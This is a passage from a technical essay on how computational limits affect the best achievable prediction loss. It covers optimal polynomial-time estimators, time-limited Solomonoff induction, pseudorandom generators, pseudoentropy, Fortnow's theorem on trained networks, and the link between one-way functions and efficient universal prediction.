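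The choice between squared error and log loss matters because an estimator that gives probability 0 to a true answer once in a trillion questions has a tiny squared error but an infinite log loss. Kosoy chose squared error partly because it also works for quantities other than probabilities.

The definition closely parallels conditional expectation. If we know only some summary $m(x)$ of a question, the conditional expectation of $f$ is the function of $m(x)$ with the lowest squared error. Kosoy replaces "functions of $m(x)$" with "efficient functions of $x$", and many of the usual rules survive up to small errors:

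- The sum of the estimators for two events that exclude each other is an optimal estimator for their union.
- The estimator for "both $L$ and $M$", divided by the estimator for $M$, is an optimal estimator for $L$ given $M$, provided $M$ isn't too rare.
- For events that are independent in a suitable computational sense, the estimators multiply.

The estimator's errors are also nearly uncorrelated with the output of any efficient algorithm, and later guarantees rely on this property. Kosoy proves that if a one-to-one one-way function exists, there are yes/no questions for which always assigning probability 1/2 to yes is optimal, even though the question determines the answer.

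An optimal estimator doesn't always exist. Suppose all questions of the same size $k$ have the same answer, but the answer is hard to compute. An algorithm with one bit of advice for each size, a hint that depends only on $k$, could answer every question correctly. An estimator that is optimal among algorithms without advice must also match those with a fixed amount of advice, because building each possible hint into the algorithm gives an ordinary algorithm without advice. The estimator would therefore have to be nearly perfect. If no efficient algorithm without advice is nearly perfect, no optimal estimator exists, and for every efficient algorithm there is another that does better by more than the error term.

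Kosoy proves that an optimal estimator exists for every problem of this kind if the advice may grow with the logarithm of the time budget. In the construction, the advice is the best short program that runs within the budget. Finding that program may take far more computation than running it, and for some problems no algorithm can find it. Kosoy suggests thinking of such an estimator as fast to run after slow preparation.

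The error term is also weaker in this theorem. For questions of size $n$ and a time budget of $k$ steps, the excess error has to satisfy

$$\sum_{k=2}^{\infty}\frac{\varepsilon(n,k)}{k\log_2 k}\le C\log_2\log_2 p(n)$$

for some constant $C$ and polynomial $p$. The weights $1/(k\log_2 k)$ add up to infinity, so the excess error must average out to zero over ever larger budgets, but it can still be large at any particular budget. By this measure, even a problem that takes $2^{(\log_2 n)^2}$ steps, which is more than any polynomial, counts as solved.

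When optimal estimators exist, they are nearly unique. If $P$ and $Q$ are both optimal, their average $(P+Q)/2$ is also efficient, and its mean squared error is $\mathbb{E}[(P-Q)^2]/4$ lower than the average of their errors. The error of $P$ or $Q$ can exceed that of $(P+Q)/2$ by at most $\varepsilon$, so $\mathbb{E}[(P-Q)^2]\le4\varepsilon$. This argument works for polynomial time limits, because the sum of two polynomials is a polynomial, but it fails under a fixed time limit, because running both predictors may take twice as long as allowed.

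### Solomonoff induction with limits on its programs

Bushnaq limits the programs in Solomonoff's mixture to a length of $T$ bits, a running time of $t$ steps and a memory of $s$ cells, which makes the mixture computable. Let $\mu$ be the true source and $\mu^*$ any program within the limits, with description length $C(\mu^*)$. The mixture's total expected loss over $N$ predictions is at most

$$C(\mu^*)+\sum_{n=1}^{N}H(\mu_n)+\sum_{n=1}^{N}D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\mu_n\,\|\,\mu^*_n),$$

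where $\mu_n$ and $\mu^*_n$ are the two sets of probabilities for prediction $n$. Without limits we can choose $\mu^*=\mu$, and the last sum is zero. With limits, $\mu$ may be too slow to run, so the bound is only as good as the best efficient predictor of the data. Bushnaq expects that some data have no good efficient predictor, and doesn't know why so much real-world data seems to have one.

For the fresh-seed records, the obvious efficient predictor assigns probability 1/2 to every bit, so the bound is about 1,024 bits per record plus the length of a very short program.

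The mixture's actual loss can be far lower because the limits apply to each program separately. A fast program can contain the seeds of the first 1,000 records. Such a program is about 138,000 bits long, with 10,000 bits for the generator and 128 for each seed. If $T$ is large enough to include such programs, the mixture's total loss on those records is at most about 138,000 bits, compared with 1,024,000 for a predictor that gives even odds on every bit. But calculating the mixture directly would mean running about $2^{138{,}000}$ programs, which takes far more computation than searching for the seeds one record at a time. Time-limited Solomonoff induction can therefore beat every feasible predictor even though each of its programs runs quickly.

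Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed a related approach, a "speed prior" that gives less weight to slower programs. Filan, Hutter and Leike (2016), in *Loss Bounds and Time Complexity for Speed Priors*, study a version that gives a string $x$ the weight

$$S_{Kt}(x)=\sum_{p\,:\,U(p)=x*}\frac{2^{-\ell(p)}}{t(p,x)},$$

where $t(p,x)$ is the time that program $p$ takes to print $x$. They prove a good bound for sources whose probabilities a polynomial-time algorithm can estimate to within a constant factor. If each prediction has a loss between 0 and 1, the extra loss over $n$ predictions, compared with a predictor that knows the source, grows no faster than $\sqrt{n\log n}$. However, calculating $S_{Kt}$ takes more than polynomial time, and the only known general method takes doubly exponential time. The predictor therefore costs much more to run than the sources it learns.

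The speed prior also nearly reaches the Bayes-optimal loss on the seed records, because it penalises data that are slow to generate. Although these records are slow to predict, a program that contains the seeds prints them quickly, so $S_{Kt}$ gives $N$ records a weight of at least $2^{-(10{,}000+128N)}$ divided by the program's modest running time.

Bushnaq derives a similar bound for Bayesian learning over a network's weights. The bound depends on the share of weight settings that give nearly the same predictions as a good reference network, instead of on program length. Bushnaq conjectures that a limited mixture of programs can match a mixture of networks, with an added penalty for describing the architecture. The converse, that a mixture of networks can match a limited mixture of programs, is probably false for some architectures and remains unproved for transformers that write out intermediate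 steps.

### What the definitions limit

| Definition | What it limits | What it leaves free |
|---|---|---|
| Bounded optimality | Speed and memory of one machine | The search for the program |
| V-information | Any property of the predictors, such as time, size or circuit depth | The search for the best predictor |
| Optimal polynomial-time estimators | Growth of time per answer, random bits and advice | Constant factors and the work of preparing advice |
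| Time-limited Solomonoff induction | Time, memory and length of each program | The number of programs |
| Speed prior | No fixed limit, but slower programs get less weight | The total cost of a prediction |

Circuit depth is the number of steps a calculation must do in sequence when everything else runs in parallel. It is the natural compute limit for a network with a fixed number of layers. *On the Role of Computation in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) instead groups an agent's possible policies by running time, and proves that for some tasks a larger time limit allows arbitrarily better performance.

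Computability alone is usually too weak a restriction on a predictor. *Approximate Universal Prediction under Interaction* (2026) finds that it doesn't remove the penalty in the paper's prediction bounds, and concludes that a useful restriction would need more, such as a uniform resource limit or a constrained learning procedure.

Another definition describes a tradeoff between computation and information. *From Grind to Grasp* (2026) measures the shortest extra input that lets a system reach a required performance within a compute limit. For example, a program might see the first 224 bits of a record and have to predict the other 800. Under a low compute limit, it needs the record's 128-bit seed as extra input. If the limit is high enough to test every seed, it needs almost no extra input.

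None of these definitions limits the computation used in training. Epiplexity and time-bounded entropy, which come up later, limit the running time and count the length of the model.

### Dependence on the machine, the data and the search

The best predictor under a compute limit depends on the machine, but Bushnaq shows that the effect is moderate for time-limited Solomonoff induction. Moving a program to another universal machine raises its running time from $t$ to at most about $t\log t$, multiplies its memory by a constant, and adds the length of a translator to the error bound. These changes can matter when a task barely fits within the limit, but they hardly matter when one optimum takes $2^{128}$ times as much computation as the other.

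Russell and Subramanian speculate that good designs should be stable across a fairly wide range of machines, excluding those so small that every detail matters or so powerful that they can compute the perfect answer. Polynomial-time definitions don't depend on the choice of machine, but they give no figure for a 128-bit seed, because a polynomial-time algorithm can store the answers to any finite set of questions.

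The best predictor under a compute limit also depends on the environment, as the Bayes-optimal predictor does. Kosoy's uniqueness result, for instance, holds on average over the given distribution, so two optimal estimators can disagree completely about questions that almost never occur. Russell and Subramanian point out that under a compute limit, an agent that keeps learning may never settle into a stable best form if its program is too small, and will have to keep rewriting itself as its knowledge becomes obsolete.

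The most serious objection for neural networks is that the best predictor may be much harder to find than to run. Kosoy proves that advice is unnecessary if we can efficiently generate questions together with unbiased estimates of their answers. The proof uses a search that runs every short program on a set of generated questions and keeps the one with the lowest error. If each program may run for a million steps, the search tests about a million programs of up to 19 bits on 130,321 questions, which takes up to $1.4\times10^{17}$ steps. Running the chosen program takes at most a million. The search still counts as polynomial because the length of the programs grows only with the logarithm of the time limit, but programs this short can't do much.

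Russell and Subramanian also prove that an agent can learn a nearly bounded-optimal program from a polynomial number of examples. They assume that a learning algorithm can find a nearly optimal decision rule for each running time. If the cipher is secure, this assumption fails for the records that share one secret key, even though a single record and its serial number contain enough information to identify the key.

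## Next-bit unpredictability and computational entropy

A cipher is secure only if efficient attackers predict badly, so cryptographers have studied the limits of efficient prediction since the early 1980s. For some data, their theorems give the lowest log loss that any efficient predictor can reach, even if no one has found a predictor that reaches it.

### Pseudorandom generators and the next-bit test

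Kalai (2025), in *Lecture 3*, gives the standard definition of a pseudorandom generator. It is an efficient deterministic function $G$ that stretches a random seed $s$ of $m$ bits into a longer string of $n$ bits. Every efficient test $T$ must satisfy

$$\big|\Pr[T(G(s))=1]-\Pr[T(r)=1]\big|\le\mathrm{negl}(n),$$

where $r$ is a string of $n$ fair coin flips. A test is any program that outputs 0 or 1, and the left side is the test's advantage. A negligible function, written $\mathrm{negl}(n)$, shrinks faster than $1/n^c$ for every constant $c$.

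The requirement covers every efficient test because a generator can pass a few standard ones and still be predictable. Stanford's *Pseudo-Random Number Generators* gives the example of a linear congruential generator, which repeatedly multiplies a number by a constant, adds another constant and takes the remainder modulo a prime $p$. Its output passes traditional statistical tests, but an efficient algorithm can recover the seed from about $\log_2 p$ bits of it.

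Blum and Micali (1984), in *How to Generate Cryptographically Strong Sequences of Pseudo-Random Bits*, used a different criterion, the next-bit test. A generator passes if no efficient predictor, given the first $i-1$ bits of the output, can guess bit $i$ with probability more than negligibly above 1/2. They built a generator for which any efficient predictor that exceeded this bound could be used to efficiently solve the discrete logarithm problem, which is recovering the exponent $x$ from $g^x$ modulo a prime.

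The next-bit test looks weaker than the general definition because the predictor has only the earlier bits. Reyzin's *Pseudorandom Generators* describes a case where this restriction seems to matter. Someone encrypts letters by combining them bit by bit with a pseudorandom string, and every letter begins with "Dear" and ends with "Sincerely". An attacker can work out both ends of the string, so the middle must be unpredictable from the bits after it as well as the bits before it.

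The two criteria are equivalent. Textbooks credit this theorem to Yao (1982), which founded a theory of the information available to feasible computation. But according to Reyzin, the theorem isn't in that paper, and Yao found the proof after the paper was published but never published the proof.

### Turning a test into a predictor

A next-bit predictor can be turned into a test that distinguishes the generator's output from uniformly random bits. The test runs the predictor on the first $i-1$ bits and outputs 1 if the guess for bit $i$ is correct. If the predictor is right with probability $1/2+\delta$ on the generator's output, the test has advantage $\delta$, because any predictor is right with probability $1/2$ on uniformly random bits.

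The proof in the other direction is called a hybrid argument. Suppose that $T$ outputs 1 more often on the generator's output than on coin flips, by a margin of $\varepsilon$. (If it outputs 1 less often, we swap its outputs.) Let $D_i$ be a string whose first $i$ bits come from the generator and whose other bits are coin flips, and let $p_i$ be the probability that $T$ outputs 1 on $D_i$. Then $D_0$ is all coin flips, $D_n$ is the generator's output, and

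$$\sum_{i=1}^{n}(p_i-p_{i-1})=p_n-p_0=\varepsilon.$$

At least one of the $n$ differences must therefore be $\varepsilon/n$ or more. For that position $i$, the following predictor works:

1. Take the first $i-1$ bits of the generator's output.
2. Flip a coin to choose a candidate $g$ for bit $i$, and flip coins for all the later bits.
3. Run $T$ on the completed string. If it outputs 1, guess $g$. Otherwise guess $1-g$.

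Let $a$ be the probability that $T$ outputs 1 when $g$ is the true bit, and $b$ the probability when it is not. If $g$ is the true bit, the completed string has the distribution $D_i$, so $a=p_i$. In $D_{i-1}$, bit $i$ is a coin flip that matches the true bit half the time, so $p_{i-1}=(a+b)/2$. The predictor is correct with probability

$$\tfrac12a+\tfrac12(1-b)=\tfrac12+\tfrac{a-b}{2}=\tfrac12+(p_i-p_{i-1})\ge\tfrac12+\frac{\varepsilon}{n}.$$

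If $\varepsilon$ isn't negligible, neither is $\varepsilon/n$, so a generator that fails some efficient test also fails the next-bit test. The predictor takes only slightly longer to run than $T$.

The proof in *Lecture 21* (Rubinfeld and Rossman, 2006) applies this method at one good position and guesses at random elsewhere. Applying it at every position gives an average advantage of exactly $\varepsilon/n$, because the differences add up to $\varepsilon$. The output of a secure generator is also just as unpredictable from right to left, because a test can reverse a string before examining it.

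Fefferman, Shaltiel and colleagues (2010), in *On beating the hybrid argument*, draw attention to the factor of $n$ lost in that argument. Suppose the first 1,023 bits of a 1,024-bit string are coin flips and the last bit makes the number of ones even. A test for evenness has an advantage of 1/2, but the first 1,023 bits are completely unpredictable.

### From advantage to log loss

If a predictor's guess is right with probability $1/2+\delta$, it can assign that probability to its guess. Its expected loss is then below 1 bit by

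$$1-H\big(\tfrac12+\delta\big)\approx\frac{2}{\ln2}\,\delta^2\approx2.9\,\delta^2\text{ bits},$$

where $H(\tfrac12+\delta)$ is the entropy of a coin with that bias. For example, a predictor that is right 60% of the time saves 0.029 bits per bit of data.

A predictor with low log loss can be used to guess the next bit. If it assigns probability $q$ to the bit that occurs, its loss on that bit is $\log_2 2q$ bits lower than at even odds, and a guess drawn from its predicted probabilities is right with probability $q$. Since $\log_2 2q\le(2q-1)/\ln2$, the average reduction in loss is at most 2.9 times the guesser's advantage over chance. For a secure generator, that advantage is negligible at every position, so no efficient predictor can achieve a loss more than negligibly below $n$ bits. The best feasible loss on the seed records is therefore about 1,024 bits.

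A serious weakness in a generator may hardly affect the loss. Suppose that a test on the records has an advantage of 0.1, which cryptographers would regard as a complete break. If the hybrid argument spreads this advantage evenly over the positions, the predictor has an advantage of about 0.0001 on each bit and saves only 0.00003 bits per record. A better predictor would average the test's results over many random completions and give slightly more probability to strings that pass. It could save about 0.03 bits per record, or 0.003% of the loss.

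### Pseudoentropy

The output of a secure generator looks as if it had $n$ bits of entropy. Pseudoentropy extends this idea to data that are only partly random. Johan Håstad, Russell Impagliazzo, Leonid Levin and Michael Luby introduced it in their proof that any one-way function can be turned into a pseudorandom generator. A random variable $X$ has pseudoentropy at least $k$ if there is a random variable $Y$ with entropy at least $k$ that no efficient test can distinguish from $X$. The records have a pseudoentropy of 1,024 bits, because $Y$ can be 1,024 coin flips.

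The definition gives only lower bounds. Vadhan points out in *Computational Entropy* that a similar definition of "pseudoentropy at most $k$" would be useless, because for every random variable there is another with very little entropy that efficient tests can't distinguish from it.

For a predictor that reads from left to right, a more suitable measure is next-bit pseudoentropy, a case of the next-block pseudoentropy that Haitner, Reingold and Vadhan (2012) define in *Efficiency Improvements in Constructing Pseudorandom Generators from One-way Functions*. Let $X_{<i}$ stand for the bits before $X_i$. A string $X_1,\dots,X_n$ has next-bit pseudoentropy of at least $k$ if there are random bits $Y_1,\dots,Y_n$ such that:

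- for every $i$, no efficient test can distinguish $(X_{<i},Y_i)$ from $(X_{<i},X_i)$;
- the conditional entropies $H(Y_i\mid X_{<i})$ add up to at least $k$.

Each $Y_i$ has to look right only after the true earlier bits, so next-bit pseudoentropy can be much higher than the pseudoentropy of the whole string. We can see the difference by adding the 128-bit seed to each record:

| Data | True entropy | Pseudoentropy | Next-bit pseudoentropy |
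|---|---|---|---|
| Record alone | 128 | 1,024 | 1,024 |
| Seed, then record | 128 | 128 | 128 |
| Record, then seed | 128 | 128 | more than 1,024 |

When the seed comes last, a test can run the generator on it and check that the result matches the record. Random strings almost never pass this check, so the pseudoentropy of the whole string is no more than its true entropy. A program that has the complete string can calculate its true probability, $2^{-128}$, with the same check. But an efficient left-to-right predictor has to predict the record before it reaches the seed. Yudkowsky's list of products followed by their prime factors is hard to predict for the same reason.

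The seed is also hard to predict, even after the record. If an efficient program recovers the seed with probability $p$, its KL divergence from the true seed is at least $\log_2 1/p$ bits, by an argument in *Characterizing Pseudoentropy and Simplifying Pseudorandom Generator Constructions* (Vadhan and Zheng, 2011). A program that can do no better than test a billion seeds succeeds with probability about $2^{-98}$, so its divergence is at least about 98 bits. A left-to-right predictor can achieve this loss by giving even odds on each of the first 98 bits of the seed, then trying every completion of the other 30.

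### Excess loss as a surplus of apparent entropy

Vadhan and Zheng proved an exact relation between pseudoentropy and prediction. Let $X$ be the context and $B$ the next symbol, and let a sampler $S$ be an efficient randomised program that takes $X$ and outputs a symbol. Leaving out small error terms, their theorem is

$$\min_{S}D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big((X,B)\,\|\,(X,S(X))\big)=\max_{C}H(C\mid X)-H(B\mid X),$$

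where $C$ ranges over the random symbols for which no efficient test can distinguish $(X,C)$ from $(X,B)$. The left side is the excess loss that even the best efficient sampler must incur. The right side is the surplus of apparent entropy over true entropy. Adding $H(B\mid X)$ to both sides shows that the lowest log loss of any efficient predictor equals the pseudoentropy of the next symbol given the context.

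No efficient predictor can do better. If efficient tests can't distinguish some $C$ from $B$, then an efficient predictor's average log loss must be nearly the same on both, because the loss is easy to compute and can serve as a test. The average loss on $C$ is at least the entropy $H(C\mid X)$, so the average loss on $B$ can't be much below $H(C\mid X)$.

The other half of the proof constructs a good predictor. Suppose every $C$ with entropy of at least $H(B\mid X)+\delta$ fails some efficient test. A standard theorem about two-player games (the min-max theorem) then provides a single test $D$, a weighted combination of small circuits, that distinguishes $B$ from all of them. The predictor gives symbol $b$ a probability proportional to $2^{kD(x,b)}$. At $k=0$ all symbols are equally likely, and raising $k$ shifts probability towards symbols that pass the test. Vadhan and Zheng choose $k$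 so that the predictor's entropy is exactly $H(B\mid X)+\delta$, and prove that its KL divergence is then

$$\delta-k\times(\text{advantage of }D\text{ in distinguishing }B\text{ from the predictor's samples}),$$

which is at most $\delta$. For a single bit, if the candidate that passes $D$ is the true one 60% of the time, the best weights are 1.5 to 1, which give probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4.

The theorem requires the number of possible symbols to be at most polynomial in the length of the context, and it can fail without this limit. If $B$ is an $n$-bit string and $X=f(B)$, where $f$ is one-to-one and hard to invert, then every efficient sampler has a large KL divergence. But $B$ has almost no surplus pseudoentropy, because a test can apply $f$ to a proposed value and compare the result with $X$. With a small alphabet, a program can estimate the probability of each symbol by running a sampler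 many times, so sampling and calculating probabilities are about equally hard. Next-token prediction meets the condition because the vocabulary is fixed however long the text is.

On the seed records, the next bit still has a pseudoentropy of about 1 bit after its true entropy has fallen to almost zero. Vadhan shows that when a sampler produces a string block by block, its KL divergence is the sum of its divergences on the blocks. The gaps between pseudoentropy and true entropy therefore add up to the record's 896 bits of excess loss.

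Vadhan and Zheng's theorem applies to English text as well as to cipher output, because it doesn't assume that an efficient program could generate the data. For English, the floor on an efficient predictor's loss is the pseudoentropy of each token given the previous ones. We have no independent way to measure this quantity. A trained model's loss gives an upper bound, but a lower bound would require a proof that efficient tests can't distinguish the text from something more random.

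### One predictor for several kinds of loss

*Generalized and Unified Equivalences between Hardness and Pseudoentropy* (Hu and Vadhan, July 2025) extended the theorem to other measures of entropy. Any convex function $\varphi$ of a probability distribution defines an entropy $H_\varphi$, the negative of the average of $\varphi$, and a matching divergence $D_\varphi$. The function $\sum_b p_b\log p_b$ gives ordinary entropy and KL divergence, and $\sum_b p_b^2$ gives the squared distance between the true and predicted probabilities as the divergence. Another choice of $\varphi$ measures the chance of guessing the outcome in one try.

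Let $g^*$ be the true conditional probabilities. Hu and Vadhan prove that, for any running time $T$ and error $\varepsilon$, there is an efficient predictor $s$ whose samples no test running in time $T$ can distinguish from real outcomes with an advantage of more than about $\varepsilon$. For every $\varphi$ in a chosen family, the same predictor satisfies

$$H_\varphi(s)-H_\varphi(g^*)\ge D_\varphi(g^*\,\|\,s)-\varepsilon.$$

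Its apparent surplus of entropy is therefore at least about as large as its excess loss, whichever measure we use. So $s$ does nearly as well as every predictor with a somewhat shorter running time, under all these measures at once. If the alphabet is small, the choice between squared error and log loss then matters much less than it did for Kosoy's estimators. For log loss, the predictor must keep its probabilities slightly away from zero.

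The construction starts from uniform predictions and corrects them whenever a test, or a suitable function of the predictor's own output, correlates with the remaining errors. The running time of $s$ is polynomial in the number of symbols, whereas the predictor in an earlier unified proof by Sílvia Casacuberta, Cynthia Dwork and Vadhan needed exponential time. The result requires the slope of each $\varphi$ to be easy to compute. Hu and Vadhan construct a convex function whose slope is not easy to compute and for which any such predictor needs a circuit of exponential size, even to pass a single very simple test.

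### Fortnow's theorem on trained distributions

These results concern the loss of the best efficient predictor. Fortnow (2026), in *How Does Machine Learning Manage Complexity?*, a paper from April, shows what the predictor itself must be when the data come from a pseudorandom generator. Let $D$ be the distribution of the generator's $n$-bit output, $U$ the uniform distribution and $\mu$ the distribution that a network has learned. Fortnow assumes that circuits of polynomial size can calculate the probabilities in $\mu$, and that $\log_2 1/\mu(x)$ is at most some polynomial in $n$ for every string $x$. Under these assumptions,

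$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(D\,\|\,\mu)\le D_{\mathrm{KL}}(D\,\|\,U)\quad\Longrightarrow\quad D_{\mathrm{KL}}(U\,\|\,\mu)\le\mathrm{negl}(n).$$

Any such predictor that does at least as well as even odds, including the one with the lowest loss, must therefore give almost even odds.

The proof compares the network's loss on a string with the $n$ bits that even odds would give:

$$f(x)=\log_2\frac{1}{\mu(x)}-n.$$

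On the generator's output, the average of $f$ is $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(D\|\mu)-D_{\mathrm{KL}}(D\|U)$, which is at most zero by assumption. On coin flips, the average is $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(U\|\mu)$, which is never negative. Since $f$ is bounded and easy to compute, a noticeable difference between the averages would give an efficient test that breaks the generator. Both averages must therefore be close to zero.

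$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(U\|\mu)$ can be very large if $\mu$ gives some strings extremely low or zero probability, so the theorem requires the bound on $\log_2 1/\mu(x)$. When the bound does not hold, Fortnow mixes $\mu$ with a tiny amount of the uniform distribution and proves that $\mu$ is still statistically close to uniform. Even a test with unlimited computation therefore has only a negligible advantage in distinguishing the two.

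Fortnow gives several reasons for treating a network as a distribution of this kind. A next-token predictor gives every complete string a probability that is easy to calculate. Polynomial-size circuits can differ arbitrarily from one input length to the next, so they can contain information that would be hard to compute. A network's weights are information of this sort, since training takes far more computation than running the network. The softmax function, which turns the network's final scores into probabilities, never outputs exactly zero. Although the largest models have only about a hundred layers, they can do any polynomial-time computation by writing out intermediate steps or running code.

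That last reason is the most debatable, because training usually scores each token after a single pass through the layers, with no intermediate steps. But the theorem doesn't depend on it. The theorem holds as long as networks are no more powerful than polynomial-size circuits, which is much easier to accept than the claim that they are equally powerful.

A network that minimises its loss therefore gives nearly even odds on every bit of the records with fresh seeds. The theorem doesn't cover the records that share one secret key, because a network can store the key in its weights. Fortnow uses a similar example, pairs $(f_k(x),x)$ made with a secret key $k$, to show that efficient training can't always find the best efficient distribution.

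### One cipher and one network

These results are asymptotic, so they guarantee nothing for 128-bit seeds. For a single generator, we can instead choose $t$ and $\varepsilon$ and require that every test running in at most $t$ steps has an advantage below $\varepsilon$, as the notes from Stanford do.

Fortnow's proof also works with such numbers. Suppose that a network's loss on any 1,024-bit string is at most 10,000 bits, and that no test using about as much compute as the network can tell records from coin flips with an advantage above one in a billion. A test can output 1 with probability equal to the network's loss divided by 10,000, so the average losses on records and on coin flips can differ by at most 0.00001 bits. The loss on coin flips averages at least 1,024 bits, so the loss on records averages at least 1,023.99999 bits. Conversely, a network with an average loss of 1,023 bits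 on fresh records would give a test with an advantage of at least 1 in 10,000, which would be an attack on the generator.

Memorising seeds doesn't help much. A network with a trillion 16-bit parameters can store about 125 billion seeds, and the chance that a fresh record uses one of them is about $4\times10^{-28}$.

The theorems that derive generators from one-way functions give almost no assurance that a generator with a 128-bit seed is secure. Håstad and colleagues' construction turns a function on $n$-bit inputs into a generator whose seed has about $n^{10}$ bits, and Haitner and colleagues consider it too inefficient to implement even for very modest sizes. Vadhan and Zheng reduced the seed to about $n^3$ bits, ignoring logarithmic factors. Even then, a 128-bit seed would correspond to a one-way function on about five bits, and anyone can invert such a function by trying all 32 inputs.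 People trust practical ciphers mainly because attempts to break them have failed.

That evidence covers only attacks people have found, but the compute-bounded optimum depends on every network of the permitted size, including any that exploit a flaw in the cipher that nobody has noticed.

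## One-way functions as the condition for a gap between the two optima

The seed records have a large gap between the Bayes-optimal loss and the best feasible loss because a secure generator produced them. If one-way functions exist, an unbounded predictor can predict some easy-to-run sources that no efficient predictor can. Otherwise, an efficient learner can predict any easy-to-run process nearly as well as an unbounded learner could.

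A function $f$ is one-way if an efficient program can compute it, but every efficient algorithm $A$ almost always fails to invert it:

$$\Pr_{x}\big[f(A(f(x)))=f(x)\big]\le\mathrm{negl}(n),$$

where $x$ is a random string of $n$ bits. The algorithm succeeds if it finds any input with the right output, whether or not that input is $x$. The best-known candidate is the multiplication of two large random primes.

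The first half of the result follows from Håstad and colleagues' construction of a pseudorandom generator from any one-way function. For the second half, Russell Impagliazzo and Leonid Levin suggested in 1990 that an efficient form of Solomonoff's induction, which they called universal extrapolation, would be possible without one-way functions. Hirahara and Nanashima (2023), who eventually worked out the details, report in *Learning in Pessiland via Inductive Inference* that Impagliazzo and Levin gave none.

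### Learning to impersonate

In *Learning to impersonate*, Naor and Rothblum (2006) studied the question using the following problem. Alice and Bob share a secret key, which Bob uses to send messages that only he should be able to produce. Eve reads the messages but doesn't have the key, and she wants to produce a next message that Alice would accept as Bob's.

In the formal model, one program draws the initial secret, and a second program repeatedly outputs a public message and updates a hidden state. Eve knows both programs but sees only the messages. After some number of rounds she stops and gives a distribution for the next message. With probability at least $1-\delta$, her distribution must be within statistical distance $\varepsilon$ of the one Alice expects. (The statistical distance between two distributions is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any event.)

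Alice knows the initial secret and the past messages, but not Bob's later hidden states. If she knew those states too, no learner could be guaranteed to match her predictions. For example, Bob could toss a coin, record the result in his hidden state and announce it in the next round. Alice would then know the next message, while the learner could only guess it.

If Eve has unlimited computation, she can work out how probable each key is, given the messages so far. If almost all the probable keys predict nearly the same next message, she uses that prediction. If they disagree, the next message will probably tell her something about the key. The key contains a limited amount of information, so the probable keys can't keep disagreeing. Naor and Rothblum prove that she needs at most $s/(\varepsilon^2\delta^2)$ rounds for a key of $s$ bits, up to a constant factor.

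The properties of Bayesian mixtures give a slightly better bound. A mixture over all keys has a total extra loss of at most $s$ bits, averaged over keys. Each round in which its prediction is more than $\varepsilon$ from Alice's adds at least $2.9\,\varepsilon^2$ bits of extra loss, so the expected number of such rounds is at most $s/(2.9\,\varepsilon^2)$. If Eve picks a round at random from the first $s/(2.9\,\varepsilon^2\delta)$, she picks one of these rounds with probability at most $\delta$. For a 128-bit key and $\varepsilon=\delta=0.1$, she picks from about 44,000 rounds.

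This takes exponential time if Eve has to consider every key. Naor and Rothblum proved that an efficient Eve can learn to impersonate every efficient Bob if and only if one-way functions don't exist. In the dataset whose records share one secret key, Bob is the program that encrypts the serial numbers, and an efficient Eve would have to break the cipher to impersonate it.

### From an inverter to a predictor

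Suppose a source is a program that turns random bits $r$ into tokens $x_1,\dots,x_n$. The function that takes $r$ and a position $i$ to the first $i$ tokens is easy to compute. If one-way functions don't exist, some efficient algorithm inverts it on typical inputs, and we can use that algorithm to predict:

1. Give the inverter the tokens so far, and obtain random bits that would have made the source print them.
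2. Run the source on those bits and record the next token.
3. Repeat this many times, and use the frequency of each token as its predicted probability.

If the inverter chose uniformly at random among all the suitable values of $r$, the second step would draw the next token with its exact Bayes-optimal probabilities. But an ordinary inverter only has to return some suitable value. For example, if a source prints its random bits, an inverter that sets every later bit to 0 always gives a valid answer, but the predictor built on it would be certain that the next bit is 0.

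Impagliazzo and Michael Luby solved this problem in 1989. They extended the function so that it also outputs a random hash of $r$, with a length suited to the number of possible inputs. The inverter must then find an input with a randomly chosen hash value, so it chooses almost uniformly among the possible inputs. The extended function is still easy to compute, so if one-way functions don't exist, an efficient algorithm can invert it too.

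With 10,000 repetitions, the estimated probability of a token is typically within half a percentage point of its probability under the sampled distribution. The predictor should also mix in a little of the uniform distribution to avoid probabilities of zero. For a fixed vocabulary, a small statistical distance then implies a small excess log loss.

This method requires the source's program. Universal extrapolation removes that requirement by replacing the program with a universal machine $U$ that runs random programs for $t$ steps:

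$$Q^t(x)=\Pr_{r\sim\{0,1\}^t}\big[U^t(r)=x\big].$$

$Q^t$ is a time-limited version of Solomonoff's mixture and has a similar bound on its loss. An efficient inverter finds suitable programs directly from the data, so there is no need to run every program.

Hirahara and Nanashima prove that their universal learner, which predicts at a randomly chosen round, needs only about $s/(\varepsilon^2\delta)$ rounds. Naor and Rothblum had believed that a learner must know Bob's program to decide when to predict, because Bob could wait until any fixed round before using his key. Choosing the round at random avoids this problem because Bob can surprise Eve only a limited number of times.

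Hirahara and Nanashima show that one-way functions also rule out efficient learners that predict labels nearly as well as any function could, on average over efficiently generated problems. If an efficient learner could do even slightly better than chance on efficiently computable functions drawn by an efficient sampler, when allowed to choose some of its training inputs, then near-optimal prediction of every efficiently generated process would be possible.

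### Conditions on the result

The source must be efficient to run on an ordinary computer with access to random bits. A table of perfect chess moves compiled by exhaustive search would not qualify. Hirahara and Nanashima make this condition precise with computational depth:

$$\mathrm{cd}^t(x)=\log_2\frac{1}{Q^t(x)}-K(x).$$

A string is deep if a short program prints it but no comparably short program prints it quickly. The learners' running time grows exponentially with depth. Efficient programs rarely print deep strings. For a suitably large polynomial $t$, the chance that the depth exceeds $k$ is at most about $t\,2^{-k}$. The seed records are shallow because a program that contains the seed prints a record quickly.

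The guarantee also holds only on average over the source's outputs and secrets, so the learner may fail on rare ones. No efficient learner could succeed in every case, because some functions are impossible for any efficient program to approximate.

The learner's running time can be a large polynomial. If the learner takes $n^{10}$ steps on an $n$-bit record, a 1,024-bit record requires $2^{100}$ steps, far more than any real machine can perform. A practical gap could therefore remain even if one-way functions don't exist.

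A function might be hard to invert at some input lengths and easy at others. In the exact theorem, an efficient learner works at all sufficiently large sizes if and only if no function is one-way even at infinitely many lengths.

The gap also depends on the size of a round. A program can imitate the fresh-seed dataset perfectly by drawing a new seed and printing a whole record, so the gap appears only when a predictor has to continue a record from its first few hundred bits.

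### P versus NP

P is the class of yes/no problems that an efficient algorithm can solve, and NP is the class of yes/no problems whose "yes" answers have proofs that an efficient algorithm can check. We can check whether an input produces a given output of $f$ by computing $f$ on it. If P equals NP, we can therefore invert every efficiently computable function, and one-way functions don't exist. A proof that they exist would also prove that P and NP differ.

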